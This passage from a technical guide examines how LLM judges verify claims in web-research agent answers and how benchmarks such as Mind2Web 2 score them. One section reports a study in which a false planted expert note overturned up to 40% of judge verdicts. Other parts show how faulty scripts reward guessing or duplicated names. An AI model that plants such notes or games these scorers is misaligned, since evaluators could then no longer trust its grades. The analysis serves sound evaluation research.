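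The page prompt allows names to differ in capital letters or minor spelling. This accommodates harmless variants, but it can also let through mistakes that the extractor carefully copied from the answer. For example, a verifier could accept "Lia" as the surname of the architect Liu Jiakun because only one letter differs. It would be safer to tolerate differences in capitals, accents and word order but not in letters.

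A script can add instructions to a particular check. For the commit ID, the verifier may ignore formatting and surrounding text, but the seven characters must match exactly. For the date, "December 7, 2023" and "2023-12-07" count as the same. Names and identifiers need different tolerances because a single wrong character in an ID can point to a different commit. Ordinary code could compare the IDs and most dates without a model call, leaving names to the model.

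A checker should also accept equivalent values in different units. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an example in which the claim is that water boils at 100 °C and the document gives the temperature as 212 °F. A specialised 7-billion-parameter verifier rejected the claim. A 1-billion-parameter model that wrote out its reasoning correctly accepted it, but that reasoning included the false statement that 100 °C equals 100 °F.

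The small model's most common error on general claims was to accept a claim because its wording overlapped with the document's, while on scientific claims it was to reject a claim because the document didn't spell out every detail. The model is too small for us to infer much about current verifiers from its error rates, but correcting the two errors requires opposite instructions, so a script's author needs to know which is more common in their task.

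### "Supported" and "correct"

The page prompt asks whether a page supports a claim, and the simple prompt asks whether the claim is correct. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) used a research assistant for a historical archive to test how much this difference matters. One of the assistant's search tools returned at most 20 documents and printed "Found 20 document(s)" even when 4,772 matched. Agents that relied on such messages made false statements about the archive.

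Jeffries gave 46 of these false answers to verifiers, two for each answer, and varied both the question and the evidence. The table shows how often they accepted the answers:

| Question | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is it supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is it correct? | 98% | 0% |

Changing the question didn't help when the evidence lacked the relevant fact, but it made a large difference once the verifiers had that fact. The 61% isn't purely error, because a verifier that must judge whether the tool output supports a claim may reasonably ignore other facts.

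The wording of the evidence can matter just as much. In a separate test, Jeffries kept the false answers fixed and rewrote the tool output to state its limits. For three of the four kinds of misleading output, this changed all 90 verdicts from acceptance to rejection. For the fourth, in which agents confused two kinds of ID number, the number of accepted answers fell only from 18 to 14 out of 30.

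Web pages can mislead a verifier by showing only some of the results. If a shop's page shows the first 20 white desks without indicating that there are more, it seems to support the claim that the shop sells 20. When a claim is about a total, or about something being the cheapest or the only one, the instruction for that check should require evidence that the page lists every relevant item.

### The answer as context

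Both prompts in *Mind2Web 2* include the user's task and the complete answer, which provide context that the short claims may lack. For example, the answer identifies "Arthur" as a contributor to a particular commit. It can also supply a condition that the extractor dropped, such as the temperature in the e-bike test.

An answer may bias the verifier by asserting what the verifier has to check. If the answer includes the sentence "IKEA's page confirms that the desk is white", the verifier receives that sentence before the page and may then accept a vague colour name on the page as confirmation.

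The closest test of this risk used an added note rather than the answer's own wording. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judge models tools to investigate an agent's work, then added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Across five datasets, including one of web-research answers, the note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct without it. Each verdict was the majority of three runs, which reduces the effect of chance.

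An answer probably has less influence than such a note. An answer is more like a note in the middle of the agent's record than one in the instructions, and the note had about half as much effect in the record. On four of the five datasets, notes claiming success also overturned fewer correct verdicts than notes claiming failure, and agents rarely claim failure.

Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts. Notes that asserted a result affected the judge much more than notes containing only a request to check, and answers consist mostly of assertions.

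Asking the verifier to explain its reasoning may not help much. In 67% to 75% of the harmful changes by the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note.

Anyone using the *Mind2Web 2* prompts could measure how the answer affects the page check by running the check with and without the answer on human-labelled claims. A stricter test would add a false sentence to the answer saying that the page confirms the claim. If verdicts change, it would be better to put the missing context into the claim and leave the answer out of the prompt.

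### DynaRev's two kinds of check

*DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) leaves out the answer when checking a claim against a page. The benchmark has 181 tasks in which the user changes the request while the agent is working. About two-fifths of the tasks come from *Mind2Web 2*. A judge model turns each requirement into one or more claims, and the requirement counts as met only if every claim passes.

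One task asks for three Batman comics from different series by the author of *Injustice: Gods Among Us Year One*. "The answer lists exactly three comics" is a *simple* claim, which the verifier can check in the final answer. "*DCeased* features Batman" is a *page* claim, which needs evidence from a page in the agent's trace.

The grader first checks the last page in the trace for evidence. If that page isn't enough, it looks for the subject's name in the pages the agent visited after the user stated the requirement. A page that contains the name is only a candidate, so the verifier then decides whether the page is about the subject and whether it shows the property.

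A comic's name in a navigation menu doesn't count as support for a claim, but a search result can if the visible filters establish the claimed property, as when a dog breed appears in a list filtered to "medium" barking.

The page verifier must not fill gaps from its own knowledge. In one of the prompt's examples, the page for *DCeased* describes a zombie outbreak and doesn't mention Batman, so the claim fails even if Batman is in the comic. The *Mind2Web 2* page prompt also requires explicit evidence, but it allows common sense, which makes the limit on outside knowledge less clear.

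*DynaRev* also requires the verifier to find the section of a structured answer that addresses a requirement, then count only the items there. Suppose an answer first links to *Injustice*, as the user requested, and then has a numbered list headed "Three Batman comic books". Without this rule, a verifier could count four comics and fail it, or conclude that the answer had wrongly included *Injustice* among the three. The rule applies both when the model writes the claims and when it checks the simple ones.

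The model's wording of page claims is less convincing. It copies the agent's own description where there is one, so if the agent writes that *DCeased* "heavily features Batman", the page has to support "heavily", although the user only asked for comics that feature him. For *Batman: The Dark Knight*, the prompt's example treats the title as enough evidence that he features in it, and only requires a page showing that the comic exists. An agent can therefore face a harder check because it said more. It would be fairer to grade correctness by whether the answer meets the user's requirement, and attribution by whether the page supports the agent's description.

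DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was both the judge model and one of the five agents in the study. It completed 43.1% of the tasks, against 42.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but that lead means little because DeepSeek graded its own answers.

### More than two verdicts

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show why a claim failed. Rao and Callison-Burch quote a claim that thermodynamics provides the laws of energy conservation, mass conservation and chemical equilibrium, but the source document covers only the first. "Not supported" is a fair verdict, but a claim would get the same verdict if the document contradicted it or discussed something else. They recommend that test datasets include a "partial" label.

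| Verdict | What the page shows | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | every part of the claim | none |
| Partial | some parts, with no evidence on the rest | the claim is too broad or needs another source |
| Contradicted | a different value or the opposite | the agent misread the page or used a bad source |
| Insufficient | nothing that settles the claim | a wrong link, or missing page content |

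The treatment of partial support can change which agent comes out ahead. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, scored each pair of a claim and a source as 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for no support. They published the average score $a$ and the share with full support $f$ for 100 reports from each of four systems. The other two shares follow from these:

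$$\text{no support} = f-a, \qquad \text{partial support} = 1-2f+a.$$

| System | Full support | Partial support | No support | Full or partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 7% | 22% | 78% |
| Qwen | 69% | 17% | 14% | 86% |
| Perplexity | 56% | 30% | 14% | 86% |
| Gemini | 55% | 36% | 9% | 91% |

Counting partial support as a failure puts OpenAI's system first and Gemini's last, and counting it as a pass reverses their positions. These are 2025 systems, and the judge's average support score for a report differed from the experts' by 0.29, on a scale two points wide, for the reports used to refine its prompts. But the reversal shows that a benchmark with yes-or-no verdicts needs a stated rule for partial support.

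The *Mind2Web 2* prompt requires the source to support the whole claim, so a partly supported claim fails. This rule suits a user who will rely on every detail. Splitting claims into smaller ones should make partial support less common.

More labels also give the verifier more ways to contradict itself. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a fact-checker with four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information and conflicting evidence. Its judge model assesses each passage separately, and ordinary code checks that the final verdict is consistent with those assessments.

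A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the model assessed the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or more. For "supported", the model must also report that the evidence covers the claim's assertions. If some passages support the claim and others refute it, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence". When a claim is about what someone said, a second model call checks that the passages establish who said it, what they said and when.

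The code replaces any verdict that breaks these rules with "not enough information". This catches some careless verdicts, but the code relies on the model's own account of the passages, so if the model misreads a passage, the code will accept a verdict that fits the misreading.

### Claims with several sources

Answers often give several links for one claim. The LLaVA script passes the whole list of commit links to one check, but the page prompt takes only one address, so the toolkit has to combine several verdicts. The script doesn't specify how to combine them. For pages in the trace, *DynaRev* has the verifier examine the candidates in order and use the first one with enough evidence.

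Accepting one good source makes sense for checking whether a claim is true. It is generous as a test of attribution, because an agent could add four useless links to a good one and lose nothing. Each extra link also gives the verifier another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepted 5% of pages, independently of one another, an unsupported claim with five links would pass with probability

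$$1-0.95^5 \approx 23\%.$$

Stopping at the first good page can also miss a contradiction on a later one.

Fan and colleagues instead test a claim against each of its sources and include every result in the score. This lowers the score for useless links, but it can also lower the score for links that support a claim only when combined. For example, one research agent's answer includes the claim that *Deadpool & Wolverine* opened in the United States and mainland China on the same day. It cites a Wikipedia page for the American date and other pages for the Chinese one. If each page covers only one country, no single page fully supports the claim, even though together they do.

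Splitting the claim by country would solve this. For claims that don't split easily, the verifier could read all the pages together, decide whether they support the claim, and note which pages contributed. The grader could report these two results separately, so that unnecessary links don't make a true claim look false.

### Eight judges and 624 citations

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judge models in July. They used one long report with cited overviews of 25 topics, from Amtrak to black holes. They edited about 60% of the claims to introduce 19 kinds of error, such as wrong dates, swapped causes and effects, and links to irrelevant pages. One edited claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum but cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one.

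The parser from *Cited but Not Verified* extracted 624 claim-citation pairs from the report. For each pair, every judge assessed whether the cited page was relevant and whether it supported the facts. Unlike the *Mind2Web 2* verifier, the judges received only the claim and the page.

To create the labels, six models answered the same 1,248 questions. A human reviewer then checked all the answers, confirming the 870 on which the models agreed and deciding the 378 on which they didn't. By these labels, 79.3% of the pages were relevant but only 18.4% supported the claim. About 40% of the claims were unedited, so many of those probably lacked support too. One reason may be that the parser gives uncited sentences a later link.

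The study reports F1 and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the labels beyond what chance would produce:

$$F_1=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}, \qquad \kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of good citations accepted, $FP$ is the number of false passes, and $FN$ is the number of false fails. $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Relevance F1 | Relevance κ | Support F1 (95% interval) | Support κ |
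|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 (0.68–0.82) | 0.701 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 (0.65–0.79) | 0.675 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 | 0.461 | 0.724 (0.66–0.78) | 0.653 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 (0.64–0.78) | 0.649 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746 | 0.343 | 0.708 (0.64–0.77) | 0.632 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 (0.60–0.73) | 0.580 |
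| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819 | 0.463 | 0.670 (0.59–0.75) | 0.615 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 | 0.523 | 0.649 (0.56–0.72) | 0.590 |

Opus 4.6 cost about 49 times as much per decision as GPT-OSS-120B, but all the F1 intervals for factual support overlap, so the study doesn't establish a best judge. The overlap doesn't prove that the judges are equally good. They all judged the same pairs, so comparing them pair by pair might reveal differences that the separate intervals don't show.

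The relevance scores vary more, partly because the prompt defines relevance as providing supporting information, which overlaps with the question about factual support. The labelling models disagreed most often when a page was on the right topic but didn't support the claim. A question only about the topic would probably have produced more consistent verdicts.

Similar F1 scores can also hide opposite habits. The published figures for GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B are enough to work out roughly how many errors of each kind they made on factual support:

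| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.671 | 0.649 |
| False fails among 115 good citations | 21 (18.3%) | 54 (47.0%) |
| False passes among 509 bad citations | about 71 (14%) | about 12 (2%) |

GPT-OSS-120B made fewer errors in total, but only because most of the citations were bad. If the same error rates held for a report with 75 good citations and 25 bad ones, GPT-5.4-mini would make about 17 errors and GPT-OSS-120B about 36. A developer therefore needs to know each model's error rates on good and bad citations, and roughly how many citations are good. With this information, the developer can also correct the final score.

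Two of the eight judges, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, also belonged to the group of six that produced the first labels. GPT-5-mini came first on relevance, and Claude Opus 4.6 came first on factual support. Whenever the six agreed and the reviewer confirmed their answer, the label matched these two models' own answers, which gave them an advantage.

Leung and colleagues point to the 378 disputed decisions as a fairer comparison. On those, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, with an F1 of 0.832. On factual support, Opus 4.6 fell to 0.672, while GPT-5.4-mini led with 0.780. GPT-5-mini's lead on relevance is therefore more believable than Opus 4.6's lead on factual support. But all the results come from a single document, and the reviewer started from the models' answers.

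### Judges with browsing tools

A judge model could also open pages and search for evidence itself. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests two judge models with and without such tools. The larger of its two search tests has 156 answers to 52 tasks adapted from *Mind2Web 2*. Human annotators wrote criteria for each answer and labelled the results. A model split the answers into single items, such as one film from a list.

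| Judge | Browsing tools | F1 | Bad items accepted | Good items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | no | 68.4 | 39.3% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | yes | 75.7 | 37.0% | 27.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | no | 62.9 | 20.6% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | yes | 82.1 | 36.1% | 17.4% |

Tools raised F1 for both models. They made DeepSeek better at recognising good items, but it also accepted many more bad ones. This may be a poor tradeoff for a grader meant to catch invented facts.

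F1 is also a weak measure here because most of the items were good. The published error rates imply that about 66% were, so a judge that accepted everything would score about 79.6. Without tools, LongCat-Flash scored 81.8, Gemini 3 Pro 81.3 and GPT-5 80.4. These scores are close to that baseline, even though they are almost as high as DeepSeek's score with tools. Shi and colleagues give false-pass rates only for the two models they ran both with and without tools, so it isn't clear how carefully the others judged.

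By the same calculation, tools raised the share of correct verdicts from about 62% to 69% for GPT-5 mini and from about 60% to 76% for DeepSeek. Accepting every claim would give 66%.

The smaller search test used 27 answers to requests for long lists, and its labels came from a majority vote of six models. Tools raised F1 from 60.8 to 65.9 for GPT-5 mini and from 63.7 to 72.5 for DeepSeek. This time, GPT-5 mini accepted far fewer bad items with tools (17.7% instead of 39.8%) but rejected slightly more good ones. Browsing doesn't reliably make a judge stricter or more lenient.

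In the larger test, about 54% of DeepSeek's remaining errors came from faulty reasoning about the right evidence, and 40% from misreading what the tools returned. Only about 6% came from failing to use a tool or choosing the wrong one, so more searching would fix few of these errors.

*AJ-Bench* leaves out tasks with fast-changing facts, such as prices, so it doesn't test some of the cases where a live search might help most. Browsing helps less when the grader is checking a claim against a cited page it has already saved. It helps more when the saved copy is incomplete, or when the grader also has to check whether the page itself is wrong.

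## Missing fields and the final score

If the extractor returns null for the commit date in the LLaVA task, the verifier has no date to check, but the grader still has to produce a score. The right score depends on why the field is empty, which the null doesn't show.

### Why a value is missing

Five different situations can look alike after extraction:

| Situation | Example | What the grader should record |
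|---|---|---|
| The agent omitted the value | The answer never mentions a date | "Not mentioned", which counts against the agent |
| The agent admitted that it couldn't find the value | "I couldn't confirm the date" | "Agent didn't find it", with the sentence quoted; the answer is incomplete but not false |
| The agent gave a value without a source | "December 7, 2023", with no link | The value, whether it is correct, and separately "no source" |
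| The extractor missed the value | The date is in the answer, but the field is null | "Extractor error", which doesn't count against the agent |
| The value doesn't exist | A contributor's profile shows no name | "Doesn't exist", once evidence confirms it; an agent that reported this was right |

An unsourced value belongs in the table because a script can treat it as missing, as the LLaVA script does when a commit ID has no link.

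Human annotators in the *Mind2Web 2* error study distinguished some of these situations. They used "information not found" when an agent stated that it had failed, and "partial missing" when it gave fewer items than the user wanted. For example, ChatGPT Search listed Nobel laureates for 2004–2014 when the user had asked for 2004–2024. The annotators judged attribution separately, so an answer could be both incomplete and unsourced.

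Even these labels leave some cases unclear. One user asked whether the actor Chris Evans could be connected, through family or politics, to a US president born before 1920. Perplexity Pro Search replied that there was no evidence of such a connection within three degrees of separation, although one exists. The annotators labelled this "information not found", but the reply is closer to a false claim than to an admission of failure. In another task, Hugging Face's Open Deep Research mishandled its search tool and only apologised for not completing the request. If an extractor returned null for both answers, the difference between them would be lost.

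A schema can record why a value is missing in a status field next to the value. The options could be "value given", "agent didn't find it", "agent says it doesn't exist" and "not mentioned". The extractor can choose among these from the answer alone, and it should quote the relevant words for every option except "not mentioned".

Extraction alone can't verify an agent's claim that a value doesn't exist. The grader needs an answer key or a page to check that. The extractor can also miss a value without any sign that it has done so. For a date, ordinary code can search the answer for anything that looks like one. For other fields, the grader can repeat the extraction for that field alone. The second request still has to allow null and require a quotation, or it may push the model to invent a value. It is needed only when a null would lower the score, so it adds few model calls.

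### Blank entries and skipped checks

In the LLaVA script, a null date fails a plain code check for text in the field, without a call to the verifier.

A missing list item has no field that could be null, so the script adds a blank fifth record to the four authors in the sample answer. Without it, the three entries that pass would score 3/4 instead of 3/5, and an agent could raise its score by leaving out any author it wasn't sure of.

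This method only works if the script's author knows how many items to expect, as in a request for five pieces of furniture. For a request for every white desk in a shop, someone would have to count the desks first.

The blank record also doesn't show which contributor is missing. The log would list the name of author 5 as not provided, although the missing person, Lysandre Debut, is fourth in the answer key. When there is a key, looking for each expected name in the answer would be more informative.

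After a failure, the software skips checks that can no longer change the result, which saves time and money. Gou and colleagues turned off this skipping when they compared the verifier's decisions with human labels. An auditor may want to do the same, since a skipped check provides no evidence about the answer. The results should at least record skipped checks separately from failed ones.

### Should "not found" earn any credit?

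A grader also has to decide what an empty or unconfirmed value is worth. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FINEVERIFY*, tested this in a system that picks the best of several answers to the same question. A model breaks the question into $m$ smaller ones, searches for evidence, and labels each answer as supported, not found or contradicted on every small question. The answer's score is the average

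$$s=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi(j_i),$$

where $\phi(j_i)$ is the number of points for label $j_i$. "Supported" earns one point and "contradicted" earns none. Zhao and colleagues tried three values for "not found", with 200 questions from each of two benchmarks:

| Points for "not found" | GPT-5-mini, BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-5-mini, DeepSearchQA | Gemini 3 Flash, BrowseComp-Plus | Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSearchQA |
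|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% | 77.0% | 66.5% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 61.0% | 76.5% | 67.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 50.5% | 73.5% | 64.5% | 85.5% |

The percentages show how often the system's final answer was right. No credit and half credit did about equally well, since a half-point difference is a single question. Full credit was worse in every case. GPT-5-mini fell to 50.5% on BrowseComp-Plus with full credit, barely above the 49.5% it got from one attempt with no selection.

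In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues gave zero points for each small question labelled "not found". This is sensible because an empty answer gives the verifier nothing to confirm or refute. If the verifier labels every question "not found", the empty answer scores 0 under this rule, 0.5 with half credit and 1 with full credit. A score of 1 would also make the system stop looking for a better answer.

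Giving missing parts half credit causes a milder version of the same problem. An answer with two supported parts and three contradicted ones scores 0.4, below the empty answer's 0.5. That ranking may be reasonable when a wrong answer is dangerous, but the empty answer contains nothing the user requested.

*Mind2Web 2* also gives a blank field no credit. When a field is literally empty, the paper's code check is more reliable than a verifier's label because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

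Neither system settles how to treat an agent that admits it couldn't find something. In FineVerify, "not found" describes the evidence, not what the agent wrote. In the LLaVA script, a wrong date, a missing date and an honest admission all score zero, so an agent trained on that score would do best to guess. A designer could change this by deducting $\lambda$ points for a wrong value. If a right value earns one point and an admission earns none, a guess that is right with probability $p$ is worthwhile only when

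$$p-\lambda(1-p)>0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

If a false value loses half a point, an agent should guess only when it is more than one-third sure. Scores in *Mind2Web 2* can't go below zero, so the simplest addition there would be a separate count of false values.

### The formula for the rubric tree

Each check at the bottom of a *Mind2Web 2* rubric tree scores 0 or 1. Each group above them gets a score from its children, which can be checks or smaller groups. For a group $v$, let $K(v)$ be its *critical* children and $N(v)$ its non-critical ones. Gou and colleagues define the score as

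$$s(v)=\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if any } u\in K(v) \text{ has } s(u)<1,\\[4pt]
\dfrac{1}{|N(v)|}\displaystyle\sum_{u\in N(v)} s(u) & \text{if all of } K(v) \text{ score 1 and } N(v) \text{ is not empty},\\[4pt]
1 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}$$

In the IKEA task, the check on the total price is critical and the five pieces of furniture are non-critical. Within each piece, every check is critical. If the total is within the budget and two pieces pass, the task scores 2/5, or 0.4. If the total is over the budget, at $650 for example, the task scores zero even if all five pieces are right.

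When a group has both critical and non-critical children, the critical ones add no points and only determine whether the average of the others counts. A critical child must score exactly 1, so marking a large group as critical can be severe. If the five pieces formed one critical group, getting four right would earn no more credit than getting none right.

A group can also be *sequential*: its children run in order, and a failure stops the ones after it. Gou and colleagues give the example of finding a paper and then its first author's email address. If the agent found the wrong paper, there is no point in checking the address. The formula has no separate case for sequential groups, so a skipped child presumably scores zero and still counts in the average.

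Gou and colleagues report two results from these scores. *Partial completion* is the average score over all tasks, and *success rate* is the share of tasks that score exactly 1. In 2025, OpenAI Deep Research had a partial completion of 0.54 but a success rate of only 28%.

### Scoring the LLaVA answer

The LLaVA script builds this tree:

```
Task (sequential)
├─ Commit (sequential)
│  ├─ ID: provided with a link, matches the key,
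│  │      appears on a linked page               all critical
│  ├─ Date is provided                           critical
│  └─ Date matches the key                       critical
└─ Authors
   ├─ Author 1
   │  ├─ Name is provided                        critical
   │  ├─ Name matches the key                    critical
   │  └─ Link leads to the author's profile      non-critical
   └─ Authors 2 to 5: the same three checks
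```

The sample answer has the right commit ID and date, with a link, but it has no profile link for Haotian Liu and leaves out Lysandre Debut. If all the linked pages are good, the author entries score as follows:

| Entry | Name provided | Name matches | Profile link | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younes B | pass | pass | pass | 1 |
| Arthur | pass | pass | pass | 1 |
| Shauray Singh | pass | pass | pass | 1 |
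| Haotian Liu | pass | pass | fail | 0 |
| (blank) | fail | skipped | skipped | 0 |

The author group gets $3/5=0.6$. The commit group gets 1, so the task score is

$$\frac{1+0.6}{2}=0.8.$$

Suppose the answer stays the same but the extractor wrongly returns null for the date. The check that the date is provided then fails. Because that check is critical, the commit group scores 0 even though the commit ID is correct. This failure stops the top-level sequence, so the author checks don't run and the task scores 0.

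Of the tree's 20 checks, three pass in this run, one fails and 16 don't run. The formula alone would still give $(0+0.6)/2=0.3$. The score falls to 0 only because the software skips the authors.

A wrong null in either of the other commit fields also brings the score down to 0, but one in an author field does much less damage:

| Field that the extractor wrongly leaves empty | Task score (0.8 without the mistake) |
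|---|---|
| Commit ID | 0 |
| Commit links | 0 |
| Commit date | 0 |
| Shauray Singh's name | 0.7 |
| Shauray Singh's profile link | 0.7 if the link check fails |
| Arthur's profile name | 0.8, because the script uses his ordinary name instead |

A designer with a limited budget should therefore repeat the extraction for the three commit fields first. If the second attempt doesn't settle whether the answer has a date, the grader could report a score range of 0 to 0.8 and send the answer to a person.

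Moving the date would also make the tree fairer. An agent that finds the wrong commit will probably list the wrong authors, so it makes sense to check the ID first. But someone who has the right commit can use the author list without the date. Suppose the task has the ID as a critical child, and the date and the author group as two non-critical children. The sample answer would still score 0.8, and a missing date would lower it to 0.3 instead of 0.

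The current tree also allows no task score between 0 and 0.5. The commit group and each author entry can only score 0 or 1, so the task score is either 0 or a value from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. An answer with the right commit and no authors gets 0.5, while an answer with everything except the date gets 0.

### Unexpected results from the script

Working through other answers by hand shows some results that the script's author may not have intended. In each of these examples, the ID is right and has a good link:

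| Answer | Author group | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Right date, all five authors, no profile links | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right date, no authors | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right date, "Arthur" in all five places with his profile link | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right date, five right authors, then five wrong ones | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right date, one wrong author, then five right ones | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| No date, all five authors with links | skipped | 0 |

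These scores hold if the extractor copies the entries as they appear, all the links provided are good, and the link check fails when there is no link.

An author without a profile link scores zero even if the name is right. The link check is non-critical, and a comment in the script describes the link as "nice to have but not essential". But this is the only non-critical check for that author, so it makes up the whole average, and marking it critical would give the same scores.

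The zero may still be the right result. The user requested the links, and Gou and colleagues' design rules require a critical check wherever it is reasonable to expect a source. The rules allow partial credit only when a partial result is useful to the user. A correct name is arguably useful without a link, so half credit would be defensible too. To give half credit, the script could keep the critical name check and add a second, non-critical copy of it. The right name without a link would then score 0.5, and a wrong name would still score 0.

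However, the script doesn't guarantee that a missing link fails. For Haotian Liu, it passes the verifier an empty source and the claim that "this" is his GitHub profile page. Elsewhere in the script, an empty source means that the verifier should judge the claim without a page. The judge model will probably reject a claim about a page that isn't there, but if it accepts the claim, Haotian Liu's entry scores 1 and the task gets 0.9. A code check for the link, like the one for the name, would ensure that a missing link always fails.

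The script can count the same contributor twice, so adding "Arthur Zucker" with Arthur's link to the sample answer would raise the task score from 0.8 to 0.9 without adding any information.

The script also ignores everyone after the fifth author, so a wrong name lowers the score by 0.1 only if it is among the first five. Checking whether each expected name appears in the answer would fix the problems with repeated names and name order. A separate check could penalise names that aren't in the key.

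The software's developer notes match the formula on the main points. In them, Gou and colleagues write that a failed critical child sets its parent's score to zero and that sequential groups stop at a failure. They describe the average for other groups as weighted, but the LLaVA script sets no weights. Some tasks changed when Gou and colleagues released all the scripts in October 2025, so an auditor should repeat these tests on the current version.

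The tests are easy to automate because they need neither an agent nor a judge model. Someone can write the extracted JSON by hand, choose the verdict for each check, and compare the resulting score with the expected one. The first round of automatic debugging for *Mind2Web 2* couldn't have revealed these problems because it treated every check as passed.

### Scoring reports without a schema

A long report with no schema has no fields that could be empty, so an omission leaves no trace in the extracted claims. The simplest score is the one that FActScore uses, the share of claims that the evidence supports:

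$$P=\frac{S}{C},$$

where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $C$ is the number of extracted claims.

Scoring a report by the percentage of its claims that are true rewards an agent for saying little. A report whose only claim is true scores 100%, while a report with 16 true claims out of 20 scores 80%, although the second is probably much more useful.

A score based on the share of extracted claims that are true doesn't account for claims the extractor misses. If an answer makes 20 claims and 16 are true, the score is 80% when the extractor finds them all. If it finds only ten and eight of those are true, the score is still 80%. If it misses only the four false claims, the score rises to 100%.

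Extractors miss claims at a noticeable rate. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) had people correct the claims extracted by *FaStfact*, their system for checking long answers. For an average answer, people kept 14.8 claims unchanged, revised 0.9 and added 2.2, so the extractor had missed about 12% of the claims it should have found.

VeriScore uses a measure called $F_1@K$, which comes from SAFE and combines the supported share with a target number of supported claims, $K$:

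$$R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}.$$

The score is zero if $S=0$. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims that the extractor finds in all the tested models' responses for a given kind of task. Their printed formula for $S$ includes a factor of $1/|C|$, which an implementation should omit because their text defines $S$ as a count.

When a report has no more than $K$ supported claims, the formula simplifies to

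$$F_1@K=\frac{2S}{K+C}.$$

With $K=20$, a report with one true claim now scores only $2/21\approx0.10$. The report with 16 supported claims out of 20 scores $32/40=0.80$.

Wan and colleagues object that $F_1@K$ never penalises length. Once a report has $K$ supported claims, adding more doesn't lower its score as long as the supported share stays the same. They also object that the choice of $K$ depends on the extractor and on the models being compared. If someone added several wordy models and the median rose from 20 to 40, the score of the report with 16 supported claims would fall from 0.80 to 0.53, even though the report hadn't changed.

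Their own version replaces $K$ with $K'$, the number of claims that people think an extractor should find in that particular response:

$$R_{K'}=\frac{2}{1+e^{\gamma|S-K'|}}, \qquad F_1@K'=\frac{2PR_{K'}}{P+R_{K'}}.$$

The constant $\gamma$ controls how quickly the score falls as $S$ moves away from $K'$ in either direction. The table uses $K=20$ and, purely for illustration, $\gamma=0.1$:

| Report and extraction | Supported share | $F_1@K$ | $F_1@K'$ |
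|---|---|---|---|
| One claim, which is true | 100% | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 20 claims, 16 supported | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The same report, but the extractor finds only 10 claims, 8 supported | 80% | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| The same report, but the extractor lists every claim twice | 80% | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| 100 claims, 80 supported | 80% | 0.89 | 0.37 |

$F_1@K'$ is good at exposing bad extraction. It falls when the extractor misses half the claims or lists each one twice, whereas duplicates raise $F_1@K$. But unlike $F_1@K$, it doesn't penalize short reports, so a report with a single true claim has $K'=1$ and gets a perfect score.

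The longest report scores low because the penalty's description doesn't match its formula. Wan and colleagues say the penalty depends on the number of *extracted* claims, but their formula compares $K'$ with the number of *supported* claims, so every false claim counts as a missing one even if the extractor works perfectly. The penalty also grows with the number of false claims, not their share, so 20 errors in 100 claims lower the score far more than four in 20. If the formula used the number of extracted claims, both reports would score 0.89.

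$F_1@K'$ also requires people to count the claims in every response, as they did for the 400 responses in Wan and colleagues' benchmark. That is too much work for everyday grading, but practical for testing an extractor on a small labelled sample.

Publishing the supported share and the number of distinct supported claims separately would make comparisons between agents clearer. A third figure could give the extractor's *coverage*, the share of the report's checkable content that the claims capture. People can measure coverage on the labelled sample and estimate it roughly for other reports from the passages that no claim's span covers. None of these figures shows whether the report answers the user's question. If the user wanted to know the e-bike's range in cold weather, someone still has to add a check that the report answers that, even when the rest of the report has no schema.

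## Errors that pass from extraction to checking

If the extractor misreads the answer, the verifier may correctly judge a claim the answer didn't make. The grade can then be wrong even though every step after extraction worked as designed.

### Five errors and what the logs show

These examples use the LLaVA, e-bike and IKEA tasks, with some details changed:

| Error | In the answer | After extraction | Likely result |
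|---|---|---|---|
| Silent correction | commit 44b5560 | commit 44b5506 | false pass |
| Dropped value | "December 7, 2023" | null | false fail |
| Lost qualifier | lost 30% of its range at −10 °C | lost 30% of its range | false fail, if a summer test found a smaller loss |
| Merged items | a white desk at $69.99 and a black one at $59.99 | a white desk at $59.99 | false fail |
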